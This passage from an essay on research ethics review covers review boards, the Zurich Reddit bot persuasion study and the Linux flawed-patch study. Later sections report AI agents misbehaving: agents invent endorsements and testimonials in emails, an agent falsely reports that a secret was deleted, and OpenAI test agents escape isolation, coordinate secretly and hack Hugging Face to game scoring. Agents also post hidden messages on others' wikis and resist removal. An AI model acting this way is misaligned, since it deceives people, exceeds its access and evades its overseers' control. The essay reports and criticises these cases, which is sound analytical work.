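If review delayed every study by the same amount of time, just as many studies would finish each year, but patients would get each new treatment later.

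Whitney and Schneider are probably right that slow review causes some deaths, but their figure for ISIS-2 mostly measures the harm from asking for consent. Larger claims rest on weaker evidence. Astral Codex Ten, reviewing Whitney's later book, summarizes it as showing that the stricter system since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. Nobody has measured either number, and a count of deaths prevented would have to include those that boards prevented by deterrence.

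Critics and defenders of review can both cite the SUPPORT trial, which compared higher and lower oxygen levels for premature babies at 22 American sites. The babies who got less oxygen had less eye disease but died more often, and pediatricians changed their guidelines as a result. Whitney argues that because review delayed the trial, doctors knew less in the meantime about how to save the babies in their care. But federal officials later found that the lead site's board had approved parental consent forms that left out foreseeable risks, including the higher risk of death.

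### Permission to ask questions

Philip Hamburger, a law professor at Columbia, objects to review boards even if they are quick and sensible. In *The New Censorship* (2004) he compares them to the officials who licensed printing in seventeenth-century England. Much research on people consists of asking questions, writing down the answers and publishing them, all of which is speech or closely tied to it. American law sets an especially high bar for making people get permission before they speak. Someone who defames or defrauds another person normally answers for it in court afterwards, whereas a researcher has to satisfy a committee first, even if she has never harmed anyone.

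Hamburger also rejects the defense that researchers accept these rules in exchange for federal money. He argues that the government should not be able to use funding to gain a power over speech, licensing, that the Constitution denies it. Universities have often made the problem worse by applying the rules to research without federal funding.

One reply is that much of what boards review is conduct rather than speech. Injecting someone with a drug is not speech, even if the doctor plans to write about it. Deceiving people to see how they react is harder to classify, but it does something to them beyond asking a question. Another reply is that the rule has narrowed. It now excludes journalism and exempts many surveys and interviews, which is close to what some critics wanted. Hyman, a professor of law and medicine, served on an American Association of University Professors committee that recommended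 in 2006 exempting surveys, interviews and observation of adults in public.

These replies work well for medicine but less well for historians whose universities still make them apply before interviewing anyone. Statistics could not settle the dispute, because it is about whether the state should require permission at all. The objection would be stronger against a rule requiring ordinary people to get approval before using an agent to write to strangers, because those people would not have taken any federal money.

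Some critics would abolish most review for more practical reasons. Murray Dyck and a colleague argued in 2013 that boards fail the standards they apply to researchers, and that responsibility should return to the researchers except perhaps in a small proportion of cases. The difficulty is that the Tuskegee researchers had that responsibility for forty years and withheld treatment from men with syphilis.

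### Whether boards protect the institution

Critics also charge that boards mainly protect the university or hospital. If a board approves a study and someone dies, the institution may face lawsuits, bad publicity and federal penalties. In 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study, the government suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins University. But if a board delays a useful study, the patients who might have benefited will never know. An institution that wants to protect itself therefore has good reason to be too cautious and to care a lot about paperwork.

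There is some evidence that worries about liability influence review boards. *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research* says that boards applied unnecessary standards to studies of how to improve care because of unclear guidance and local worries about liability. The panels that Lidz observed spent much more effort on consent forms than on weighing risks, as one would expect if they were worried about lawsuits. But the Common Rule has very detailed requirements for consent, so boards that simply wanted to obey it might do the same.

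Even a board that answers to an institution can protect people, because an institution that fears a scandal has a reason to prevent injuries. According to WHO's *Research Ethics Review Committee (ERC)*, most of the committee's 27 members are WHO staff, and evaluators credited it with protecting both participants and WHO's reputation. These aims conflict when a measure helps the institution in court but doesn't help the participant. For example, a twenty-page consent form may prove that a hospital disclosed every risk, but a frightened patient is unlikely to read it.

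## Experiments on online communities that passed through review

Two university teams ran secret experiments on online communities, and an ethics committee reviewed each team's work. One team used AI accounts to argue with people on Reddit. The other sent deliberately flawed code to the people who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Both communities found out and were furious.

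### Secret accounts on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". The forum has about 3.8 million members and bans comments written by AI. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich posted 1,783 AI-generated comments there, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The team did not tell the posters, the moderators or Reddit.

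*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an unsigned draft, describes the researchers' method. Their software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalized condition, they also received another model's estimates of the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the third condition, a model trained on comments that had won deltas imitated the forum's style.

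In every condition, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and a language model chose among them in a knockout tournament. One of the team's accounts then posted the winner, usually after a delay of about 15 minutes so that the reply did not look automatic. The researchers say that one of them checked every comment for harmful content.

The personalized replies won deltas 18 percent of the time, the generic ones 17 percent and the imitations 9 percent, compared with about 3 percent for human replies. These numbers probably overstate how persuasive the AI was. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analyzed only the 478 that nobody later deleted, and deletion may have depended on how the discussion went. Giving a delta also takes little effort, and the researchers did not check whether anyone still held the new opinion a week later. But the AI also did better than almost all the forum's regular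 human contributors, so it was probably good at winning deltas.

Profiling the posters, the most intrusive part of the experiment, seems to have added almost nothing to its main result. The difference between the personalized and generic replies was about one percentage point, well within the margin of error. The researchers could not have known this in advance.

The AI accounts also used invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and described the abuse in detail. Another wrote "as a Black man" critical of Black Lives Matter, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the instructions to the profiling model falsely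 said that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy.

### Advice that nobody had to follow

The researchers submitted the plan to the ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024, as one of four studies in an application about using AI to reduce political polarization. It was the only one of the four with AI bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules.

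The third piece of advice was incompatible with the experiment because the forum banned AI comments. The researchers could have complied only by getting the moderators' permission or moving the experiment elsewhere, and they did neither. The university told 404 Media that the committee's assessments "are recommendations that are not legally binding" and that the researchers were responsible for their own project. Yet the researchers say in their draft that the committee approved the study.

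Swiss law probably explains why the committee had so little power. According to the committee's guidance for applicants, the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the national law on human research covers diseases and the structure and function of the body. A committee run by the canton reviews those studies. A study that records only behavior usually falls outside the law and goes to the faculty's own committee. An experiment on people's opinions therefore gets the weaker kind of review, however many people it involves. An American board's refusal, by contrast, is binding on the research it covers.

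The moderators also complained that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments they originally planned to personalized ones without going back to the committee. Under the 2025 guidance, researchers with an application covering several studies decide for themselves whether a change is big enough to require a new application. The Common Rule would have required approval before the switch.

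It is also unclear whether this was the university's experiment. The university says the lead researcher left in September 2024 and began the study afterwards, and that none of its staff or students were working on it at the time. But Science's *'Unethical' AI research on Reddit under fire* reported that the researchers held positions there. If the university is right, even a binding decision might not have stopped the lead researcher, who no longer worked there, though it would have made it harder for the team to claim approval.

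A stronger committee might still have missed the worst part of the experiment, an AI posing as a trauma therapist. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst says she would have insisted on the moderators' permission and on telling participants afterwards, so that they could withdraw their data. She thinks the fake therapist would probably have kept the study from being classed as low-risk, but admits she might not have foreseen it. The models wrote each comment during the experiment, so a committee could not have read the comments in advance, as it can with survey questions. It would have had to set a rule about what the accounts could claim to be.

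### The backlash

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on March 17, 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and told the forum's members on April 26.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports the researchers' defense. They said that people on the forum ask for arguments against their views, that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The first point has some force, since the accounts did not push arguments on people who had come for something else, such as support in grief. But people on the forum had not asked for false evidence, such as a made-up story of rape.

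The university at first supported publishing the results. In a reply that the moderators quoted, it said the project yielded important insights, that the risks were "minimal", and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. According to the moderators, it also said the lead researcher had received a formal warning. Casey Fiesler, who studies research ethics at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell worried that people may stop debating on the forum if they suspect they are arguing with bots.

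Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, then announced that the company had banned the accounts and was sending the university and the researchers "formal legal demands". The researchers apologized, said they would not publish, and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The university promised to investigate and to adopt a stricter review process that would include consulting online communities before experiments.

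The university's findings and the outcome of Reddit's demands do not seem to be public. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation when she spoke to Swissinfo, partly because she did not know whether the university or individuals were responsible. The contents page of her office's 2025 report, on datenschutz.ch, lists no section on the case.

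The committee's guidance from September 2025, five months after the scandal, does not mention online communities or platform rules. It does require researchers to explain any deception immediately after collecting the data. If they collected the data covertly, they must also get each person's written consent before using it. Getting written consent from thousands of anonymous Reddit users would be very hard, so enforcing the rule would probably stop most experiments like this one.

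Reddit's own conduct was open to criticism. A spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* asks why, if so, Reddit waited for the moderators to complain before banning the accounts. The volunteer moderators did most of the work of finding out what had happened and explaining it to the members.

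### What the accounts wrote

With Reddit's permission, the moderators released an archive of the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed 1,532 of them, using a language model to label each one.

They found that the accounts claimed a first-person identity, such as a job, a race or an experience, in 43 percent of the comments, and appealed to personal experience as a source of authority in 65 percent. Software has no childhood or career, so these claims were false. The rape survivor and the shelter worker were extreme examples of something the accounts did often.

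The percentages are approximate. Jaidka and Ahmed checked the identity labels by hand on only 100 comments, though they found no systematic errors. Their comparison with human commenters, who appealed to authority much less often, relies on earlier studies rather than replies in the same discussions. They also say that cues for common reasoning errors appeared in the large majority of comments, and name confirmation bias among the most frequent. But their own count puts confirmation bias at 24 percent and no single type above 44 percent.

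Several hundred comments with false identities got past a researcher who was supposedly checking each one. The researcher was looking for harmful content and evidently did not think a fake biography was harmful. Human supervision is a common safeguard in plans for AI studies, and a committee should ask what the supervisor will be looking for. In this case, the forum's members would have wanted the supervisor to look for very different things than the researchers did.

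### Flawed patches for Linux

Anyone can propose a change to the Linux kernel, and its maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide what to accept. For a paper on what they called "hypocrite commits", Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could exploit this by submitting small improvements that secretly introduced security flaws. In August 2020 they sent the maintainers a few such patches under false names. By their account, they waited for a maintainer to react, then pointed out the flaw and supplied a correct patch before anyone could add the bad code to Linux.

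The researchers did not go to a review board first because they did not think they were doing research on people. They asked the university's board only after a summary of the paper appeared in late 2020 and critics complained. The board decided that the work was not human research. The researchers gave a similar explanation in public, saying that they had studied the process for reviewing patches, not anyone's behavior, and had collected no personal information.

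This is the same narrow reading of "human subject" as in the hotel example, and it is weak here. The process the researchers were studying consisted of people reading code. They wrote to those people and recorded whether they noticed the flaw, which is information about how well someone did their job. The board's best defense is that the paper was about a system's weaknesses and did not set out to judge any individual. But a study of whether nurses catch prescription errors is also about a system, and few boards would say it has no human subjects.

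The dispute escalated in April 2021, when a student from the same group submitted more patches that the maintainers considered useless. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, assumed they were another experiment. He wrote that the community did not appreciate "being experimented on", banned contributions from the university and set out to remove about 190 of its earlier ones. The researchers said that the new patches were a sincere attempt to fix bugs and had nothing to do with the earlier study.

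The university's computer science department suspended the research almost immediately and promised to investigate how it had gained approval. The researchers apologized for using the maintainers' time without permission and withdrew their paper from the conference that had accepted it.

The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board then organized a check of 435 contributions from the university. Reviewers found that 349 were correct and 39 needed fixing. Most of the others were obsolete or had already been fixed. The advisory board also concluded that maintainers had caught or ignored all the deliberately flawed patches, so the experiment seems less informative than the researchers believed. The main harm was lost time and trust, which a review board that thinks mainly about injuries and privacy could easily overlook.

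If the board had classified the maintainers as human subjects, it could still have waived their consent, but only after considering their interests. It could also have suggested getting permission from someone senior in the project. Neither step helps if the researchers come to the board after they have sent the patches.

### Can moderators consent for a community?

Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) discuss both cases in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*. They compare such experiments to medical challenge studies, in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine or learn how a disease spreads. A "social challenge study" likewise exposes people to something potentially harmful, such as bots, misinformation or flawed code, to study the effects.

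The comparison is useful because the medical studies strictly limit exposure. Doctors use the lowest dose the study needs, watch the volunteers closely and keep them from infecting anyone else. Sen and colleagues want social researchers to think about dose and contagion too. One study they cite found that merely asking survey participants about conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 3 percent. The effect mostly disappeared when the survey included an alternative explanation alongside each theory. An experiment on a forum is harder to contain than a survey, since readers can repeat a bot's false story to people who have never visited the site.

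The biggest difference is that people in a medical challenge study have agreed to take part. When individual consent is impracticable, Sen and colleagues suggest asking a representative, such as a forum's moderators, or posting a public notice with an easy way to opt out. Another possibility is broad consent, in which people agree in advance to a general type of research without hearing about each study. They say these measures add protection but don't replace a researcher's other duties, and that nobody yet knows how to get effective consent on a large scale.

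Hurst thinks moderators should have the same role as a school's administration. A researcher who wants to study pupils asks the school first, because the school is responsible for protecting them. Moderators know their forum and can often spot problems that a university committee would miss. The moderators of r/changemyview had helped with many earlier studies. But they said they would have turned this one down, according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025).

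But a school's permission does not replace the consent of the pupils and their parents, and moderators have a weaker claim to speak for others than a school does. The members of r/changemyview did not elect its moderators. The moderators cannot know which of nearly four million people would be distressed by a fake account of rape, and they have no authority over people who read the forum without joining. A friendly moderator might also agree too easily. So it makes most sense to let moderators veto a study, but still require the researcher to satisfy a review board about the risks to everyone else.

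This would have been enough to stop the Zurich experiment. It could also have worked in the Linux case, because the project's recognized leaders could have agreed to a test without warning everyone who reviewed patches. Companies similarly hire people to try to break into their computers and tell only a few managers. But strangers whom an agent emails one at a time don't belong to a common group, so there is no one who can agree on their behalf.

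### Would asking have spoiled the experiment?

The researchers could have told the moderators about the experiment and asked them to keep it secret. People may behave differently when they know they are arguing with an AI, but that is only a reason not to label each comment. The likelier problem was that the moderators would refuse, which would have been an answer to the researchers' request, not a flaw in their method.

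The moderators could also have posted a general notice that some accounts might be running an approved experiment with AI over the next six months, and told people how to opt out. This would have made some posters more suspicious and probably reduced the number of deltas. But people online increasingly suspect they are talking to machines anyway, so results from slightly wary people might be more useful than those from trusting ones.

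Researchers can also recruit volunteers and hide only part of the plan. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment on 3,160 participants, some of whom used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the chatbot had moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. A study like this can measure covert persuasion without sending bots into anyone's community. If volunteers agree to use an experimental chatbot and learn its full purpose later, they have at least consented to take part in research.

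An experiment with volunteers does not answer quite the same question. The Zurich team wanted to know how AI performs among people who are not thinking about research, and whether those people would notice it. Volunteers cannot fully reproduce those conditions. A review board would have to decide whether the extra realism justified the deception. The best evidence that it did is in the Zurich draft, where the researchers say that nobody on the forum ever raised the concern that their comments came from an AI. That is useful to know, but the team could have tested it with a few harmless comments on a topic such as public transport, without inventing any trauma.

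### OpenAI's test on downloaded posts

OpenAI used the same forum to test its models' persuasiveness without posting anything there. It took existing posts, had its models write replies, and paid evaluators to rate both these and human replies for persuasiveness. In early 2025 the company reported that its models did better than roughly 80 to 90 percent of the human writers. In their complaint about the Zurich experiment, the forum's moderators pointed out that OpenAI had worked from a downloaded copy of the forum "without experimenting on non-consenting human subjects", according to Retraction Watch.

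OpenAI's test used people's writing without asking each of them. The company has an agreement with Reddit to use its content, and the Common Rule's exemption for publicly available information would probably cover a similar university study. Some people object to this kind of research too. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper whose authors retracted it after complaints that it had distressed the community it studied, even though they said they had ethical approval. But a poster whose old argument is used in a test is harmed much less than one who confides in a fake survivor of abuse.

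An evaluator who rates an argument as persuasive in this test may not hold the opposing view, so a high rating doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind. The test also cannot show whether a community would detect the AI. Still, its results support much the same conclusion as the Zurich experiment, that these models argue better than most people on the forum. A committee could reasonably have told the Zurich team to run a test like this first, and then explain what they still needed to learn from people who did not know they were in an experiment.

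## People affected by agents without agreeing to take part

The researchers in Zurich and Minnesota chose which communities to experiment on, but an agent with an open-ended task can affect people nobody had in mind. In 2025 and 2026, agents belonging to a charity, a university lab and an AI company all affected such people, although the lab and the company had tried to isolate theirs.

### AI Village's emails

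Sage, an American non-profit, runs AI Village, where AI agents pursue goals together in public view. Each agent has a computer, internet access and a Gmail account, and shares a group chat with the others. Sage is the operator, and the companies whose models it uses, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, are the providers. The staff usually set a new goal each week and rarely intervene, because they want to see what the agents do on their own.

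Over two weeks in late 2025, four agents running Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists, according to Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* The agents' goals included reducing global poverty as much as possible and creating a popular daily puzzle, and neither goal mentioned email. The agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

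Most of the emails also contained false statements. For the poverty goal, the agents had built an online tool for checking which benefits a person might qualify for. Only one charity, Heifer International, answered their emails, and two of its representatives separately turned them down. The agents then told other charities that Heifer had validated the tool, and eventually that Heifer was deploying it around the world. They also told journalists that teachers were already using the puzzle in class, and made up testimonials from those teachers.

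Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sent seven emails, all truthful. This is weak evidence that it is more honest, because most of the Claude agents were also fairly accurate until they had sent five or ten emails.

Tekofsky published this account in November 2025, mainly to discuss whether AI models lie. On Christmas Day, Sage gave the agents a new goal, "Do random acts of kindness", and one of them sent thank-you emails to several famous programmers. One recipient was Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. The agent had found his address in the public record of a code change. Pike posted a furious, obscene reply on social media, objecting to the whole AI industry as well as the email.

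Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, used the project's public logs to reconstruct what had happened. He argued that Sage should not have let agents send unsolicited email to real people without a human checking it first. He thought the earlier discussion of false statements had missed this point, since agents will obviously make mistakes. He also disliked the signature, "Claude Opus 4.5", because it led some readers to blame Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment.

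Adam Binksmith, who co-created AI Village, replied that the agents had not emailed many people until recently. They needed email accounts because Sage wanted to see how well they could do real work, such as running a shop or organizing an event. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, but accepted that Sage should probably have acted during the poverty project. Sage had now told the agents not to send unsolicited email. Hawking reports in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* that Binksmith also defended the project itself, saying it was "generally valuable and important" to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals.

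Binksmith is probably right about the time lost, since it takes a minute to read a thank-you note. But his estimate holds only while few people run projects like this. If a thousand operators set their agents the same goal, Pike could get a thousand notes. Counting only lost time also leaves out the harm to Heifer, which answered politely and then had its name used in emails to other charities to promote something it had rejected. Heifer would not have seen those emails.

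Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes a stricter policy that Sage had in place by June 2026. Before an agent contacts a person or posts on a website meant for people, it must send the staff the message and the recipient's name. The staff approve the message only if it would provide "substantial value" to the recipient. Sage introduced this policy because agents often overestimated how useful their messages would be, or did not consider it at all.

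Sage's policy is stricter than a review board's rules in one respect. A board can approve a study that does nothing for its subjects if the knowledge is valuable enough, but Sage counts only the value to the person who gets the email. The policy is weaker in other respects, because the people who approve the messages also run the project, agents can reply without approval to anyone who writes to them, and the policy relies on agents following instructions. As Willison pointed out about the earlier ban, an agent with a browser could open an email account elsewhere.

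It is unclear whether anyone reviewed the project's ethics before it started, since neither Tekofsky's account nor Binksmith's mentions a review. The Common Rule did not require a review unless Sage had federal support for the work. Even with that support, Sage could have argued, like the researchers in the hotel example, that it was studying agents and not the people they wrote to.

### Agents of Chaos

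The second case began as a security test. For *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a team led by researchers at Northeastern University set up six agents using OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to email, chat and a computer. The team first told the agents to send greetings to members of the lab. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

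The eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people other than their operators, wasted computing power, were deceived by impersonators and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. One agent, Ash, gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Ash also promised to protect a secret, wiped its own email setup, and reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still on the email company's server. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email but forwarded the whole email, including the number, when someone asked for it.

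Some attacks failed. For example, the agents refused to help forge emails. The researchers were looking for proof that serious failures could happen, so the study does not show how common such failures are.

Several precautions limited the harm to outsiders. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, away from anyone's personal files, and used a private chat server. The Social Security number was that of a fictional graphic designer in Texas. The attackers were volunteers who knew they were dealing with AI agents. When the agent Ash wiped its email setup, its operator replied, "You broke my toy".

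The agents were also less independent than the paper's title suggests. People started most of the agents' actions, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents tended to ask for instructions even after being told to work alone. The same precautions might not contain a more independent agent.

Even so, some effects reached outside the lab, because the researchers had given the agents access to the internet and to Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents. In a post about its first week of emailing, Ash named six of the lab's researchers without their consent. After another of Ash's posts, an agent from outside the lab put Ash on a public list of offenders for stealing a password. The researchers learned about the list from acquaintances.

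Shapira and colleagues use the word "responsibility" only for people and institutions, never for agents. But they do not say who is responsible when an agent leaks private data. It could be the person who asked for the data or whoever built the agent without adequate safeguards. Shapira and colleagues leave the question to lawyers, policymakers and other researchers. The operators clearly had some responsibility for the Moltbook posts, because they had connected the agents to a public website, and Ash's operator had asked for at least one of the posts.

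The paper's description of its methods does not mention an ethics review, so it is unclear whether a board considered the study. A board might have decided that the study had no human subjects because the researchers were studying software. Most of the changes the paper reports are repairs. Ash's operator reinstalled the email program, and Ash deleted the researchers' names from its memory files after one researcher complained.

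### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was both the provider and the operator of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It was testing how well several models could attack software, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities, and had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another.

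The isolation failed on both counts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, another safety group. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had made. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

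Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as written and were looking for another way to pass. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, along with passwords and other credentials. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. In late July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used accounts on four other services without permission, and said it was notifying the services' owners. The agents also harmed OpenAI's own research computers, but the company found no effect on its customers' data.

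Some people at OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. On July 5, after the agents' activity crashed an internal service, the security team opened an investigation. The team fixed some weaknesses and let the tests resume. OpenAI says that the leaders handling this incident did not know about the message board.

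The agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI did not detect its agents' activity until July 19. OpenAI linked that activity to the intrusion on July 20 and told Hugging Face and the public on July 21. Hugging Face therefore had to defend itself without being able to ask OpenAI to switch the agents off.

OpenAI had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This may slightly overstate the software's ability, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying what the agents had done. But even a much less sensitive monitor might have detected hundreds of agents discussing an attack.

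OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. It also temporarily stopped some training, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a stopping rule that, like a clinical trial's boundaries for harm, does not require firm proof.

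OpenAI's safety and security committee oversaw the company's review of the incident. The company's accounts do not mention any prior ethics review of the tests. A non-profit and the state of California have each since sued OpenAI over the attack.

### Message boards on other people's websites

In another set of incidents, the agents had no instructions to attack anything. OpenAI had apparently asked them to answer research questions by reading the web and had not allowed them to post. They found ways to post anyway and used other people's websites to trade answers.

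The best-documented site is DseWiki, an old German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. Seetharaman and Satter reported the story for Reuters in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* on September 4, 2026, when independent researchers published their findings. The researchers found more than 15,000 edits by agents, beginning in May. When the site's moderator started deleting the pages in June, the agents made backup copies.

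OpenAI knew about this before the public did, but how long before is unclear. Two people told Reuters that company officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. According to the researchers' report, quoted in Clark's *Import AI 472*, activity on the wiki plummeted a day after OpenAI found out. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company knew even before the Hugging Face attack, citing visits to the site by OpenAI's computers.

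He also criticizes OpenAI for leaving the wiki out of METR's investigation. OpenAI told Reuters that the two incidents were unrelated, and they do seem to have involved different groups of agents. But the wiki showed that agents with a harmless task would communicate in secret and resist attempts to stop them, which would have been useful to know when deciding whether to run a much riskier test in July.

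OpenAI acknowledged the wiki incident on September 5 and said more transparency was needed, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that, within days, other investigators had found messages on more than ten other sites, including a high school teacher's chemistry wiki and link-shortening services at two universities.

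The attributions vary in quality. On some sites, investigators matched usernames and text to those on DseWiki or traced the activity to computers of a kind OpenAI uses. But Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reported that volunteers could not connect most of the new sites they found to any company.

DseWiki's operator spent hours cleaning up. Helmut Leitner, who hosts that wiki and five others the agents used, told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him. He said the responsibility lay with the people and organizations behind the machine. If OpenAI had written to him when it first found the messages, he could at least have warned the people who run the sites.

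On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary plan for disclosing unexpected behavior by its models, along with reports on six incidents. It also introduced a process for reporting safety problems inside the company, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). OpenAI had already signed a European code of practice with deadlines for reporting some incidents, but the deadlines did not cover this kind of event, according to *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026).

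On October 5 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that agents it believed were OpenAI's had edited its wikis without approval and had tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool. Their traffic may also have contributed to a partial outage in May. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the foundation found no sign of compromised systems or data, and that the edits were not on pages general readers would see. The foundation had to run its own investigation to learn this, about five months after the outage.

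It is not publicly known whether anyone at OpenAI reviewed the ethics of the web-reading tasks. A review board would probably have found that they involved no human subjects.

### Which harms a reviewer could have foreseen

The wasted time at AI Village was the easiest harm to predict, because an agent with an email account and a goal that strangers could help with will probably write to them. A reviewer could have asked Sage how many people the agents might contact and who would check the messages. By Christmas, Sage also had evidence from the 300 emails its agents had already sent.

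A review board might still have let the emails through. Reading an unwanted email is a minimal risk by ordinary standards, and the Common Rule's criteria barely cover whether people resent being used in someone else's project. Pike was not angry about losing a minute. A reviewer would have learned more by asking a few programmers how they would feel about automated thank-you emails than by only estimating the risk of injury.

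False statements like these were predictable, because language models were already well known for making things up. They are harder to catch than to predict, since someone checking one email about Heifer could not tell that it was false without knowing what Heifer had said. Sage's later policy helps, but its published test covers only an email's value to the recipient. The staff would also need to consider the people and organizations the email mentions.

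Shapira and colleagues expected their agents to expose private data, so they used invented data in some tests. They did less to prevent the agents from publishing facts about real people. A reviewer who saw Moltbook on the list of tools would probably have asked what the agents might post there, and could have required a person to approve each post.

A security specialist would have had good reasons to ask what would happen if the isolation failed, though nobody could have predicted from OpenAI's test plan that the agents would attack Hugging Face specifically. The company was telling models to break into software, with fewer safeguards than usual and without monitoring their reasoning. OpenAI's models had also never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among these.

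The damage became much easier to foresee once the tests were under way. By July 5 OpenAI had seen agents communicate without permission, reach the internet and crash one of its services. A reviewer who knew all this would have had a strong case for keeping the tests switched off. But the people who decided what to do in July had not heard what their colleagues saw in May.

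## Oversight boards and outside assessors at AI companies

Some people whose job is to question plans like OpenAI's sit on boards that AI companies have set up. Others work for outside assessors, independent organizations that examine a company's models or safety practices. How much a board or assessor can achieve depends mostly on who appoints it, what it may see, whether it acts before a release, whether it can stop one, and whether it can publish freely.

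### Facebook, Google and Axon

After the outcry over its emotion experiment, Facebook set up an internal review panel. Its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, announced in October 2014 that senior researchers, engineers, lawyers and privacy and policy staff would examine sensitive projects, including studies of deeply personal subjects such as emotions. The panel could object before an experiment began. But its members all worked for Facebook, and users had no reliable way to find out what it had approved.

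In March 2019, Google named eight people to an external council to advise it on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it, before it had met. The company had picked every member itself, so it could not cite a neutral selection process when people objected to its choice.

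Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, at first followed its AI ethics board's advice. In 2019 it agreed not to put facial recognition on its body cameras. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a plan to put such drones in schools. Nine of the twelve board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The members had no power to stop the plan. They could embarrass the company by resigning, but they could do that only once.

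In *Governing AI-Driven Health Research* (2021), Phoebe Friesen and colleagues criticize industry ethics boards for often being advisory, internal and hidden. A company can ignore an advisory board, and the members of an internal board depend on the company for their jobs. If the board is also hidden, outsiders can't tell whether either problem has weakened it. Axon's board was advisory, but its members came from outside the company and spoke publicly, so people know what happened.

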